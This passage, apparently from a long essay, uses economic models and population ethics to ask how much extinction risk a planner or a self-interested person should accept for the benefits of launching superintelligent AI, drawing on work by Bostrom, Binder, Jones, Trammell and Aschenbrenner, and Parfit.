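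If medicine cures ageing without the gamble, the planner becomes the one who accepts more risk. Suppose S is a modest permanent future in which ten billion people at a time live 1,400-year lives, just as happy as in F, for ten thousand years. The person gets 1,400 years either way, so the gamble only adds a chance of dying, and they refuse it however small the risk. The planner still compares 10¹⁴ life-years in S with 10¹⁸ in F and accepts a risk of up to 99.99 per cent.

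The person's refusal is ordinary prudence. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. If a passenger with 40 years to live valued those five minutes like any other five minutes of life, the jump would be worth taking only if the risk were below about one in four million. The person in the modest future has even less to gain than this passenger.

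They would have something to gain if life in F were also better. If each year were twice as good, their break-even risk would be 50 per cent, and if it were ten times as good, 90 per cent. Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching eventually could still be best, though there would be no hurry, provided that life afterwards would be much better, people were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving.

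A planner whose motto is "Minimize existential risk!" would accept a 99.99 per cent chance of extinction if the alternative were a future that permanently held a ten-thousandth of what it could have held. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, that future is itself an existential catastrophe. Declining the gamble therefore makes a catastrophe certain, while taking it lowers the chance to 99.99 per cent.

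Following the motto can still lead the planner to the wrong choice when the loss is smaller. In an example from Forethought, a strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioweapons but make all of later civilization 5 per cent less valuable. The planner should reject it, because a 99 per cent chance of the full value is better than 95 per cent of it for certain. Under the motto, the planner would accept the government, because a 5 per cent loss is too mild to count as an existential catastrophe. Self-interest would also favour the government if only later generations bore the loss.

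Few people would accept a risk as high as 99.99 per cent, as the planner would. Forethought's researchers write that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. Anyone who shares that intuition has a reason to doubt that value is linear.

In each comparison, the risk a chooser will accept depends on how much of the best outcome they keep by declining the gamble. If the launch is 70 years away, the person keeps 3 per cent of it and the planner keeps 99 per cent, so self-concern makes a chooser accept more risk. In the modest future, the person keeps all of it and the planner keeps a ten-thousandth, so self-concern makes a chooser accept less.

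### Dangers that build up during the wait

A 70-year wait looks cheap to the planner partly because the example assumes that nothing else will wipe out humanity in the meantime. Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy superintelligent AI drops that assumption. A launch carries a one-off risk x of extinction, which falls as safety research continues. Until the launch, humanity also faces a yearly chance b of extinction from everything else, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. A successful launch ends that background danger. The aim is simply to maximize the chance of reaching a flourishing future, which after a wait of t years is

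W(t) = e^(−bt) · (1 − x(t))

Here e^(−bt) is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and 1 − x(t) is the chance that the launch then succeeds. Waiting lowers one and raises the other. The planner should wait for as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing by a bigger percentage each year than b, and launch when the two are equal. If research cuts the risk at a constant rate r, this happens at

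x* = b / (b + r)

In Binder's example, research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The planner should therefore launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, this takes 38 years and gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of a flourishing future.

A constant background risk also limits how long the planner should wait. If a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the planner should never wait more than 693 years, even for a perfectly safe launch, because humanity would have only an even chance of surviving that long. At that background risk, a percentage point of safety would justify a delay of 10 to 20 years, instead of the ten million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

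Binder's formula is almost the same as the one Bostrom later derived for individuals, x* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), except that Bostrom's uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. A person dies if humanity does, and can also die alone, so the personal figure is always higher. Binder makes the same point about anyone who cares mainly about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals. For instance, a government that fears nuclear war might put its own chance of destruction well above humanity's.

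The table assumes a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent. The government's 1 per cent is an illustration, and the person's figures come from Bostrom's formula.

| Chooser | Yearly danger while waiting | Launches when the risk is | Wait | Humanity's chance of a flourishing future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
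| Threatened government | 1% | 9% | 17 years | 90% |
| Person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years | 81% |

Selfish actors stop waiting sooner because each year of waiting is more dangerous for them, but this hardly applies to a healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying from causes other than extinction is about 0.07 per cent. A successful launch would not change that chance and would remove only the 0.1 per cent background risk, as it would for the planner. At that age, their break-even risk is also about 0.9 per cent. They would probably still want to launch before the planner's 38 years had passed, because their chance of dying will rise as they get older.

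Binder worried that spreading a safety technique might bring the launch risk below a selfish actor's threshold while it was still above humanity's. In the model, this does no harm if only the selfish actor can launch, because the actor then launches either sooner at the same risk or at a lower risk.

Publishing a safety technique does harm only if a more careful rival would otherwise launch first. Suppose a laboratory's secret technique has cut its own risk to 5 per cent, while the government's systems still carry a 60 per cent risk. The laboratory plans to launch at about 1 per cent, and the government at about 9 per cent. If research cuts both risks by a tenth each year, the laboratory will launch after 16 years, two years before the government would. If the laboratory publishes, the government will launch immediately at 5 per cent, so secrecy is better for humanity. But if the laboratory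 were a few years further behind, the government would launch first at 9 per cent, and publishing would be better.

Self-interest can also make governments cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models purely self-interested rival countries and finds that each one's best response is to pause when the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on the gap in capabilities between them. A secure and prosperous country is much like the person in the modest future, since it already has most of what it could hope to win. Catastrophe in this model includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, and the paper uses 15 per cent as its estimate of the risk.

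### Rough personal thresholds

A few people have said what risk they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would accept perhaps as much as a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter", and some readers mistook it for his estimate of how dangerous AI was. By the break-even formula, his figure implies that he considers a future without those answers at least 98 per cent as good as one with them.

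Häggström treats the Faust parameter more broadly, as the risk of extinction at which a person would want to halt AI development. He doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double figures. He also warns against applying the same number to each new AI system. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The formula gives another reason not to reuse the number. Each successful release improves the world that the next one puts at risk, so the acceptable risk should fall unless the next release offers correspondingly larger benefits.

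In another online discussion, a commenter guessed the highest extinction risk that different kinds of people would accept to switch on a superintelligent AI. In this scenario, switching it on would lead to either extinction or bliss spreading through the reachable universe, and the risk could be made very low only by waiting a long time.

| Chooser | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Strong longtermist | 1 in 10 billion |
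| Weak longtermist | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average person | 1% |
| Someone who counts only people now alive | 10% |
| Selfish researcher | 30% |
| Older selfish researcher who loves fame and power | 90% |

These figures are one person's "super rough guesses". The commenter was surprised that selfishness made so little difference. In the list, a selfish researcher would accept only three times as much risk as an altruist who counts only the living, while a strong longtermist would accept a billionth of that altruist's risk. Selfishness matters far more with climate change, where a selfish person bears only a tiny share of the harm they cause. If an altruist favoured a carbon tax of $100 a tonne, a selfish person should behave as if the tax were about ten billion times lower. Someone who launches a dangerous AI, however, risks their own life along with everyone else's.

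The guess of 10 per cent for someone who counts only people now alive lies between the results of Bostrom's formula, which gave 6 per cent with the real death rate and 19 per cent with the assumed one. The strong longtermist's threshold of one in ten billion is much harder to justify. Assuming research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Binder's formula gives a threshold that low only if the background extinction risk is about one in a hundred billion per year.

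If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a strong longtermist who starts from a 50 per cent launch risk and won't launch until it falls to one in ten billion will wait about 212 years. By then there is a 19 per cent chance that something else has destroyed humanity. The chance of a flourishing future is 81 per cent, the same as if the purely self-interested person had launched after nine years.

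## How much do diminishing returns to wealth lower the acceptable risk?

The gambles so far have mostly offered extra years of life or extra lives. AI might also make people much richer, but wealth has diminishing returns. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk is worth running for faster growth (working paper, Jones 2023; published version, Jones 2024).

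In his simple model, consumption per person grows at a rate g for as long as AI runs, and each year of running it carries a chance d of human extinction. When the planner switches AI off, both the growth and the risk stop. If AI runs for T years, consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−dT). Jones simplifies further by making all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume c for ever. For N people who discount the future at a rate ρ, expected utility is

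EU = e^(−dT) · (N/ρ) · u(c)

Here u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and death has a utility of zero. One more year of AI adds g·c·u′(c) to the utility of every future year, where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. It also brings a chance d of losing u(c) in every future year. The planner stops when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens at a consumption level c* where

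v(c*) = g/d, with v(c) = u(c) / [c·u′(c)]

The quantity v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Suppose that g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent. One more year of AI then raises consumption in each future year by a tenth, but carries a 1 per cent chance that people lose those years altogether. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption (v = 6), so the expected loss for each future year is 0.06 years' consumption. This is less than the gain of 0.1, so the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops AI when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If d is 2 per cent, the expected loss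 is 0.12 from the beginning, and the planner never switches AI on.

### The curvature of utility

How rich people have to get before v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + ln c when γ is 1, which economists call log utility. The constant ū sets how much better life is than death, and Jones chooses it so that v is 6 at today's American consumption. The number γ is the curvature. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much. (Bostrom's γ of 0.26 described diminishing returns to years of life, which are much weaker. Economists often call γ "risk aversion", but here it stands only for diminishing returns, not for the separate attitude of risk avoidance.)

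The table gives Jones's results for 10 per cent growth.

| Curvature | Rise in consumption, d = 1% | Years of AI | Extinction risk | If d = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times | 40 | 33% | Never starts |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% | Never starts |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% | Never starts |

These risks are lower than the break-even risk for a whole package because the planner who chooses them is free to stop at any point. With log utility, a 55-fold rise raises the utility of a year from 6 to 10. A planner who had to take the whole rise or none of it would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent. This limit falls to 14 per cent at a curvature of 2 and 8 per cent at 3.

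Those last two figures would hardly rise if AI made everyone infinitely rich, because utility is bounded when the curvature is above 1, with ū as the ceiling. Jones (2025) made the point informally in a November 2025 talk, saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. At a curvature of 2, a year of life in the United States today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum, so the break-even risk for infinite consumption is one in seven. At a curvature of 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the break-even risk is one in thirteen.

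This calculation assumes that consumption would not grow at all without AI. If it would have grown by 2 per cent a year anyway, people would have approached the ceiling without AI. When Jones allows for this in a second model, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls to 7.1 per cent at a curvature of 2 and 2.6 per cent at 3.

Log utility has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of economics assumes a curvature above 1, with values between 1 and 2 common. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 1.5 as a central estimate. In Jones's simple model, that would mean running AI for about eight years at a total risk of 8 per cent, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent in return for infinite consumption. Estimates of curvature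 come from ordinary choices, such as how much to save or work, so applying them to a 55-fold rise in consumption is a large extrapolation.

The ceiling may also rise. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), a post about Jones's paper, mentions Trammell's point that people keep inventing new things to buy. Someone with infinite wealth today may live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, who could not have bought antibiotics. If AI speeds up invention, it could raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it, which would make the gamble worth more than Jones's figures suggest.

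Uncertainty about d matters as much as curvature. Jones says he made up his values of 1 and 2 per cent, yet a planner with log utility would run AI for 40 years at 1 per cent and not at all at 2 per cent. If the planner thought both values equally likely and could learn nothing more, the best running time would be about seven and a half years. In practice people would learn, both by waiting and by using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this learning and finds that restraint today has an option value, because society can still halt later if it discovers that the technology is too dangerous.

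### Longer lives

Medical progress could make the gamble much more attractive, because the ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life. In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between never using AI and using it permanently, which carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows 2 per cent a year and people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10 per cent or immediately makes consumption infinite, and it may also halve the death rate. The table shows the break-even risks.

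| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When the utility function has a curvature of 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy justifies taking far more extinction risk than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that death rates and extinction risk are "in the same units". To a self-interested person, dying alone is no different from dying with everyone else, so a cure for cancer can directly offset some extinction risk, whereas a higher income barely raises utility.

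Most of the figures with a halved death rate are a little above 25 per cent. Jones discounts future years by 1 per cent a year, on top of the 1 per cent chance of dying, and the value of a stream of equally good years is inversely proportional to the sum of those rates. Halving the death rate lowers the sum from 2 to 1.5 per cent, so life without AI is worth three-quarters as much as life with it, and the break-even risk is 25 per cent. Greater wealth accounts for the remaining few points. Bostrom's figure was higher, at 97 per cent, because he compared 40 years with 1,400 and did not discount them.

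### One person or everyone

In the simple model, the planner and an average self-interested person accept the same risk. N and ρ multiply both the gain from another year of AI and the expected loss, so they cancel out of the stopping rule. A self-interested person with L years left has an expected utility of e^(−dT)·L·u(c), and L cancels in the same way. The planner accepts the same risk whether it counts only people now alive or every later generation too.

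In the earlier examples, the person and the planner disagreed because the gamble changed how long each could expect the good life to last. In Jones's simple model, success makes every future year better by the same factor, whether there are forty or a billion, and extinction removes them all, so the two agree. They agree only if everyone has the same wealth, nobody grows richer without AI, all the growth arrives at once, and AI changes neither the length of lives nor the number of people. They must also not see extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones notes that many people do see it as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

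Unequal wealth is the first reason the agreement fails. The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so richer people have more to lose and less to gain. The table gives the risks, calculated from Jones's formulas, that people at three levels of consumption would choose if g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent.

| Person's consumption | Log utility | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
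| Half the US average | 37% | 11% | 9% |
| US average | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Twice the US average | 28% | 0% | 0% |

A planner has to choose one level of risk for everyone. Suppose half the population consumes half the average and the other half consumes one and a half times the average. At a curvature of 2, the poorer half would choose a risk of 11 per cent and the richer half about 0.5 per cent. A planner who added up everyone's utility would choose 7 per cent. This is more than the 4 per cent that someone with average consumption would choose, because the poor gain the most from growth.

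These formulas don't work for the world's poorest people, because Jones fitted the constant ū to Americans. At a curvature of 2, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, has negative utility, which would mean that billions of people would be better off dead. Jones's more general point, that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth, is still plausible.

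The gains may be unequal too. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household faces some chance of a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much larger. The leap may leave the household's share of the economy unchanged, or shrink it so much that the household ends up poorer than before. The household can veto AI, but doing so permanently reduces its consumption by a fixed fraction. If its curvature is above a certain threshold, it vetoes AI even when development would be efficient for society as a whole. The people building AI may have the opposite bias. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and so be more willing to take the gamble.

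Ordinary economic growth also makes the person and the planner choose differently, even if everyone is equally rich. Houlden extends Jones's simple model so that the risk builds up over time and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year once AI is off. At a curvature of 1.01, this cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15. In another of his cases, the planner no longer runs AI at all.

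For log utility, the new stopping rule is

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/d − g₀/r

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the rate at which the chooser discounts the future for any reason, including the chance of dying. AI now has to be judged by how much growth it adds, so the first term falls from 10 to 8. The second term is there because extinction would also destroy all the growth still to come, which matters more to someone who looks further ahead.

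The discount rate therefore no longer cancels out. A planner who discounts by 1 per cent a year gets 8 − 2 = 6, which v has already reached, and so never switches AI on. A self-interested person who is equally patient but has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, and so expects to live another 40 years, discounts by a total of 3.5 per cent. This person would run AI for about 14 years, at a 13 per cent risk of extinction. Someone with ten years left would run it for 18 years, at a 17 per cent risk. At a curvature of 2, neither the planner nor the person with 40 years left would start. Only someone with a total discount rate above 7 per cent would.

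Houlden also lets the planner pause before running AI, while safety research lowers the yearly risk. If the risk falls by about 10 per cent a year, a five-year pause cuts it from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27 per cent. His original results favoured a pause only if the risk fell quickly and either returns to wealth diminished slowly or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had chosen a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones without checking whether it was the best of all. The corrected code finds pausing worthwhile in more cases than the original table shows.

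The widest disagreement comes when the choice affects how many people will ever live. Suppose that the population grows at a rate n while AI is running. Houlden shows that, for a planner who adds up everyone's utility, this growth offsets the extinction risk directly, and the stopping rule becomes

v(c*) = g/(d − n)

If n is half a per cent and d is 1 per cent, the planner stops when v reaches 20 instead of 10. The planner then uses AI for 11 years and accepts a 10 per cent risk of extinction at a curvature of 2, or 140 years and a 75 per cent risk with log utility. If n is at least as large as d, the planner never has a reason to stop. A self-interested person gains nothing from the extra people and still accepts a risk of 4 per cent at a curvature of 2, or 33 per cent with log utility.

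The same effect explains the most surprising figures in Jones's paper. When he lowers the discount rate to give later generations more weight, the break-even risk at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. But in this model births per person stay the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and a patient planner values all the additional people.

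Jones gives a simpler example to show that permanent population growth isn't essential. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50 per cent risk. But this example still doubles the number of life-years. If only a fixed number of people could live at a time, longer lives would mean fewer births and the same total number of life-years. On the total view with linear value, the planner would then accept no risk for the sake of longer lives, even though each person now alive could still gain a great deal from them.

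### Wealth and safety

People who would refuse a gamble because they value their lives far more than extra wealth should also be willing to pay a lot to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, this valuation could justify spending 5 per cent of national output on safety every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The main exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective safety measures.

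Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a theory of growth on this willingness to pay. They argue that faster technological progress may lower the total risk of extinction, even if the planner discounts the future heavily and cares little about humanity's long-term survival.

Their first argument doesn't involve wealth. Suppose that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, as it might if the danger comes from weapons that already exist. The total risk is then

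X = ∫ [d(A) / s(A)] dA

where d(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A and s(A) is the speed of progress at that level. Humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−X). Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If technology has to pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, taking a century over it gives a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction, while taking 50 years gives 4.9 per cent. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, because the risk would continue until it eventually killed everyone. But this argument helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, extinction is certain at any speed.

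Their second argument gives a reason to expect that it will. In each period a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, by banning dangerous technology or paying for protection against it. While people are poor, they need the consumption and have less to lose, so the planner lets the risk grow along with technology. Once they are rich, giving up some consumption lowers their utility only slightly, and the planner starts to reduce the risk. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

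Whether the yearly risk falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on the curvature of utility. If curvature is above 1, the risk eventually shrinks exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 (log utility) or less, the planner keeps choosing so much consumption that extinction is certain in the end, even under the policy the planner considers best. Each year's extra consumption is worth the risk by the planner's own standards, so choosing it isn't a mistake.

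In their illustration, the curvature is 1.5, the discount rate is 2 per cent and the yearly risk today is 0.1 per cent. The risk then keeps rising for about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap that moved technology ten years ahead would skip about 1.1 percentage points of accumulated risk and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 points. This small gain would come on top of higher consumption, so growth and safety would not conflict.

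The result is different in Jones's model because the risk comes from developing new technology, and stopping is perfectly safe. If each step carries the same risk however quickly people take it, the total risk depends only on where they stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if taking several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them one by one, faster progress can raise the total risk. Good policy can offset this when one safety measure covers many experiments, as monitoring waste water for new diseases does. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately doesn't have this advantage. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize the assumption that stagnation is safe, since some dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero.

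That conclusion is about technology as a whole, and it doesn't follow that speeding up AI alone would be safer. In an example from their 2024 paper, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival drops from above zero to zero. They also say that their results are not an argument against strict regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from getting such regulation sooner.

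The second argument also works only if governments respond sensibly to danger. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 post about an early draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they become. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people might underestimate the risk from AI until after an AI's values have become fixed, and by then their greater willingness to pay for safety might come too late.

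## Is it a loss if future people never exist?

In the empty universe, nearly everything the impartial planner could lose is the wellbeing of people who will exist only if the gamble succeeds. If it fails, everyone now alive dies early, which is a loss to each of them, but the people who would have been born later never exist. Many people find it obvious that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On that principle, the planner can count the absence of later generations as a loss only if existing can be better for a person than never existing.

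### Can existing be better than never existing?

The philosopher John Broome argues that living can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were better for Anna to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Anna for it to be worse for, so living can't be better for her. By the same reasoning, a life of nothing but agony is no worse for the person who has it than never existing.

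Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that "better for" relates three things: two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they come about, but the person has to be real. Anna is real, so her life can be better for her than never existing. If she had never lived, one of the three things would have been missing, and nothing would have been better or worse for her. Broome's conclusion therefore needs an extra premise, that whatever is better for someone would still be better for them if the alternative had come about. The philosopher Krister Bykvist has proposed such a premise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the premise seems obvious only because we normally compare two outcomes that both include the person.

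Arrhenius and Rabinowicz read Bykvist's premise as coming from the idea that an outcome is better for someone only if that person has more wellbeing in it. They agree with him that a person who never exists has no wellbeing, which is different from having a wellbeing of zero, so they need another account of "better for". They suggest asking what Anna's guardian angel, who cares only about her, would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life to no life, and no life to a miserable one. This is intuitive, but it may be circular. If preferring something for Anna's sake just means preferring what is better for her, appealing to the angel can't explain what "better for her" means. They admit this in a footnote and reply that a circular analysis can still be instructive.

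Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that reasoning like Broome's implies that no world is better than any other for anyone. For example, we can compare a happy life for Anna with a wretched one. If she had never been born, there would have been no Anna for the happy life to be better for. If what is better for a person can't depend on which world is actual, then the happy life isn't better for her even though she does exist. They conclude that, even if existing can't be better for someone than never existing, this argument doesn't explain why.

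The philosopher Ingmar Persson makes a bolder claim, that never existing is worse for the possible people who never exist. In *Persson's merely possible persons*, Bykvist and Campbell find his argument invalid as stated and think that a repaired version still has highly problematic premises. The milder claim is easier to defend. If F comes about, it is better for its people than never existing, but if E comes about, it is worse only for those who died.

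Neither answer settles what the planner should do. Broome denies that existing can be better for anyone than never existing, yet he thinks adding good lives can make the world better. Derek Parfit thought being caused to exist can be good for a person without being better for them. Someone could also accept that Anna's life is better for her than never existing and still deny that anyone had a reason to create her. The planner therefore still needs a rule for ranking outcomes that contain different people.

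### What each view implies for the gamble

Some of these rules depend on the number of lives as well as the number of life-years. Suppose that people live 1,400 years each in F and 70 years each in S. F's 10¹⁸ life-years then make up about 700 trillion lives, and S's 10¹⁴ life-years make up about 1.4 trillion. Each year of life counts as one unit of wellbeing.

*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) gives formulas for the main rules, where wᵢ is the lifetime wellbeing of person i and n is the number of people who ever live.

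On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing (Σwᵢ), so every good life adds to it, no matter how many there already are.

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each life's wellbeing before adding up the results, so a life makes the outcome better only if it contains more than c. If c is 35 good years, a 70-year life counts for half its wellbeing, and F is still vastly better than E. If c is 100 good years, each 70-year life counts as a loss of 30, which makes S worse than the empty universe. The planner would then take the gamble whatever the risk.

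The average view ranks outcomes by the average number of good years per person, counting everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, including everyone now alive, and that extinction today would leave them with an average of 30 good years each. The average would then be 30 in E, 68 in S and 1,400 in F, for a break-even risk of 97 per cent. Even if people in S also lived for 1,400 years, there would be too few of them to offset the short lives of the past, and the average in S would be about 630. The planner would then accept a 56 per cent risk of extinction to reach F, where a larger number of long lives raises the average to 1,400.

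The variable-value view multiplies average wellbeing by g(n), which rises with the number of people, n, but levels off towards a ceiling. Each extra person therefore counts for less as the population grows, and eventually for almost nothing. If g(n) = n/(n + 10¹²), it reaches half its ceiling at a trillion lives.

The asymmetry adds to the person-affecting view the claim that creating a miserable life makes the outcome worse, even though creating a happy life doesn't make it better. The table has two versions of the asymmetry. In the first, extra happy lives have exactly zero value, and one later life in 10,000 is as bad as a normal life is good. In the second, adding happy lives makes an outcome neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as it was before.

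| View | Value of an outcome | Break-even risk if lives in S last 70 years | If they last 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Σwᵢ | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Critical-level, c = 35 | Σ(wᵢ − 35) | 99.995% | 99.99% |
| Critical-level, c = 100 | Σ(wᵢ − 100) | Accepts any risk | 99.99% |
| Average | Σwᵢ / n | 97% | 56% |
| Variable-value | g(n) · Σwᵢ / n | 97% | 94% |
| Person-affecting | Σwᵢ for existing people | 97.1% | 0% |
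| Asymmetry, happy lives worth zero | Existing people's wellbeing minus later misery | Refuses at any risk | Refuses at any risk |
| Asymmetry, happy lives incomparable | No single number | None | None |

The figures for the average view assume that only humans count. Mogensen reports a result by Christian Tarsney and Teru Thomas that when there is a very large population a choice can't affect, the average and variable-value views behave almost like a critical-level view, with c equal to that population's average wellbeing. Most of the creatures that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals. If their average wellbeing were about zero and they far outnumbered the people in F, both views would give nearly the same 99.99 per cent as the total view.

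On the average view, adding mildly miserable people would be an improvement if those lives were worth less than zero on average, as some philosophers fear. Parfit made a similar point. He imagined people whose lives are much worse than nothing, and tyrants who torment them but promise to make their children suffer slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better if these people had children, a conclusion most population ethicists find extremely implausible.

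The person-affecting row has the same figures as the row for the purely self-interested person, because the number of people alive cancels out. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the standpoint of this person-affecting planner, who is completely impartial but accepts a 97 per cent risk when a self-interested person with average prospects would, and refuses all risk when that person would. Impartiality therefore doesn't determine whether to take the gamble until the planner has decided which people to count. The same decision is needed if people choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whose life they will have.

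### Different people in every future

Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose excludes almost everyone in the future. Who is born depends on which people have children together and exactly when they conceive. A choice as large as launching superintelligence would change both everywhere, and within a few generations F and S would have no one in common. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

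Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare two futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, everyone born later has an excellent life, while in the other, the same number of entirely different people have hellish lives. If existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, the excellent future isn't better for anyone, so the person-affecting view implies that it isn't better at all.

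The asymmetry deals with this case because the hellish lives count against the future that contains them. It doesn't help if the choice is between happy 1,400-year lives and happy 70-year lives. Another solution, from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, is that the excellent future is better for its people than never existing. But then F is better than E for 700 trillion people, and the planner no longer has a reason to ignore them.

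The best reply for someone who wants to keep ignoring the unborn is probably to have the planner match each person in the smaller future with someone in the larger one, as if they were the same person, and compare the two lives in each pair. Long lives then count as better than short ones. Any happy people left over count for nothing, so the planner still has no reason to regret E for the sake of the unborn.

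Pairing works for two futures at a time, but the existential gamble has three outcomes. Between S and F, 1.4 trillion pairs each gain about 1,330 years. Between E and F, only the eight billion people now alive gain, because nobody born later has a partner in E. The gain from S to F is therefore about 170 times the gain from E to F, even though S is better than E. No utility scale can fit these comparisons, so the planner has no break-even risk without a further rule for gambles.

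The same problem affects a popular argument for caring about the distant future. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains Greaves and MacAskill's argument that people who doubt that extra lives are valuable can still try to improve the lives of the large population that will exist anyway. This is persuasive if "anyway" means that many people will exist whatever we do. But a strict person-affecting view requires that the same individuals exist whatever we do, and almost none will.

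### Too many dull lives

The total view can compare outcomes in which different people exist, because it considers only the sum of wellbeing. Its best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, the total view implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit illustrated such lives by imagining people who never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes.

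The conclusion is even harder to accept as a gamble. Suppose the planner already has F for certain but could instead gamble on a future of 10²² people, where each person's whole life is worth only as much as one good year. The total value of that future is ten thousand times that of F. The planner would give up 700 trillion long and happy lives for a one-in-10,000 chance of the dull future, and extinction otherwise.

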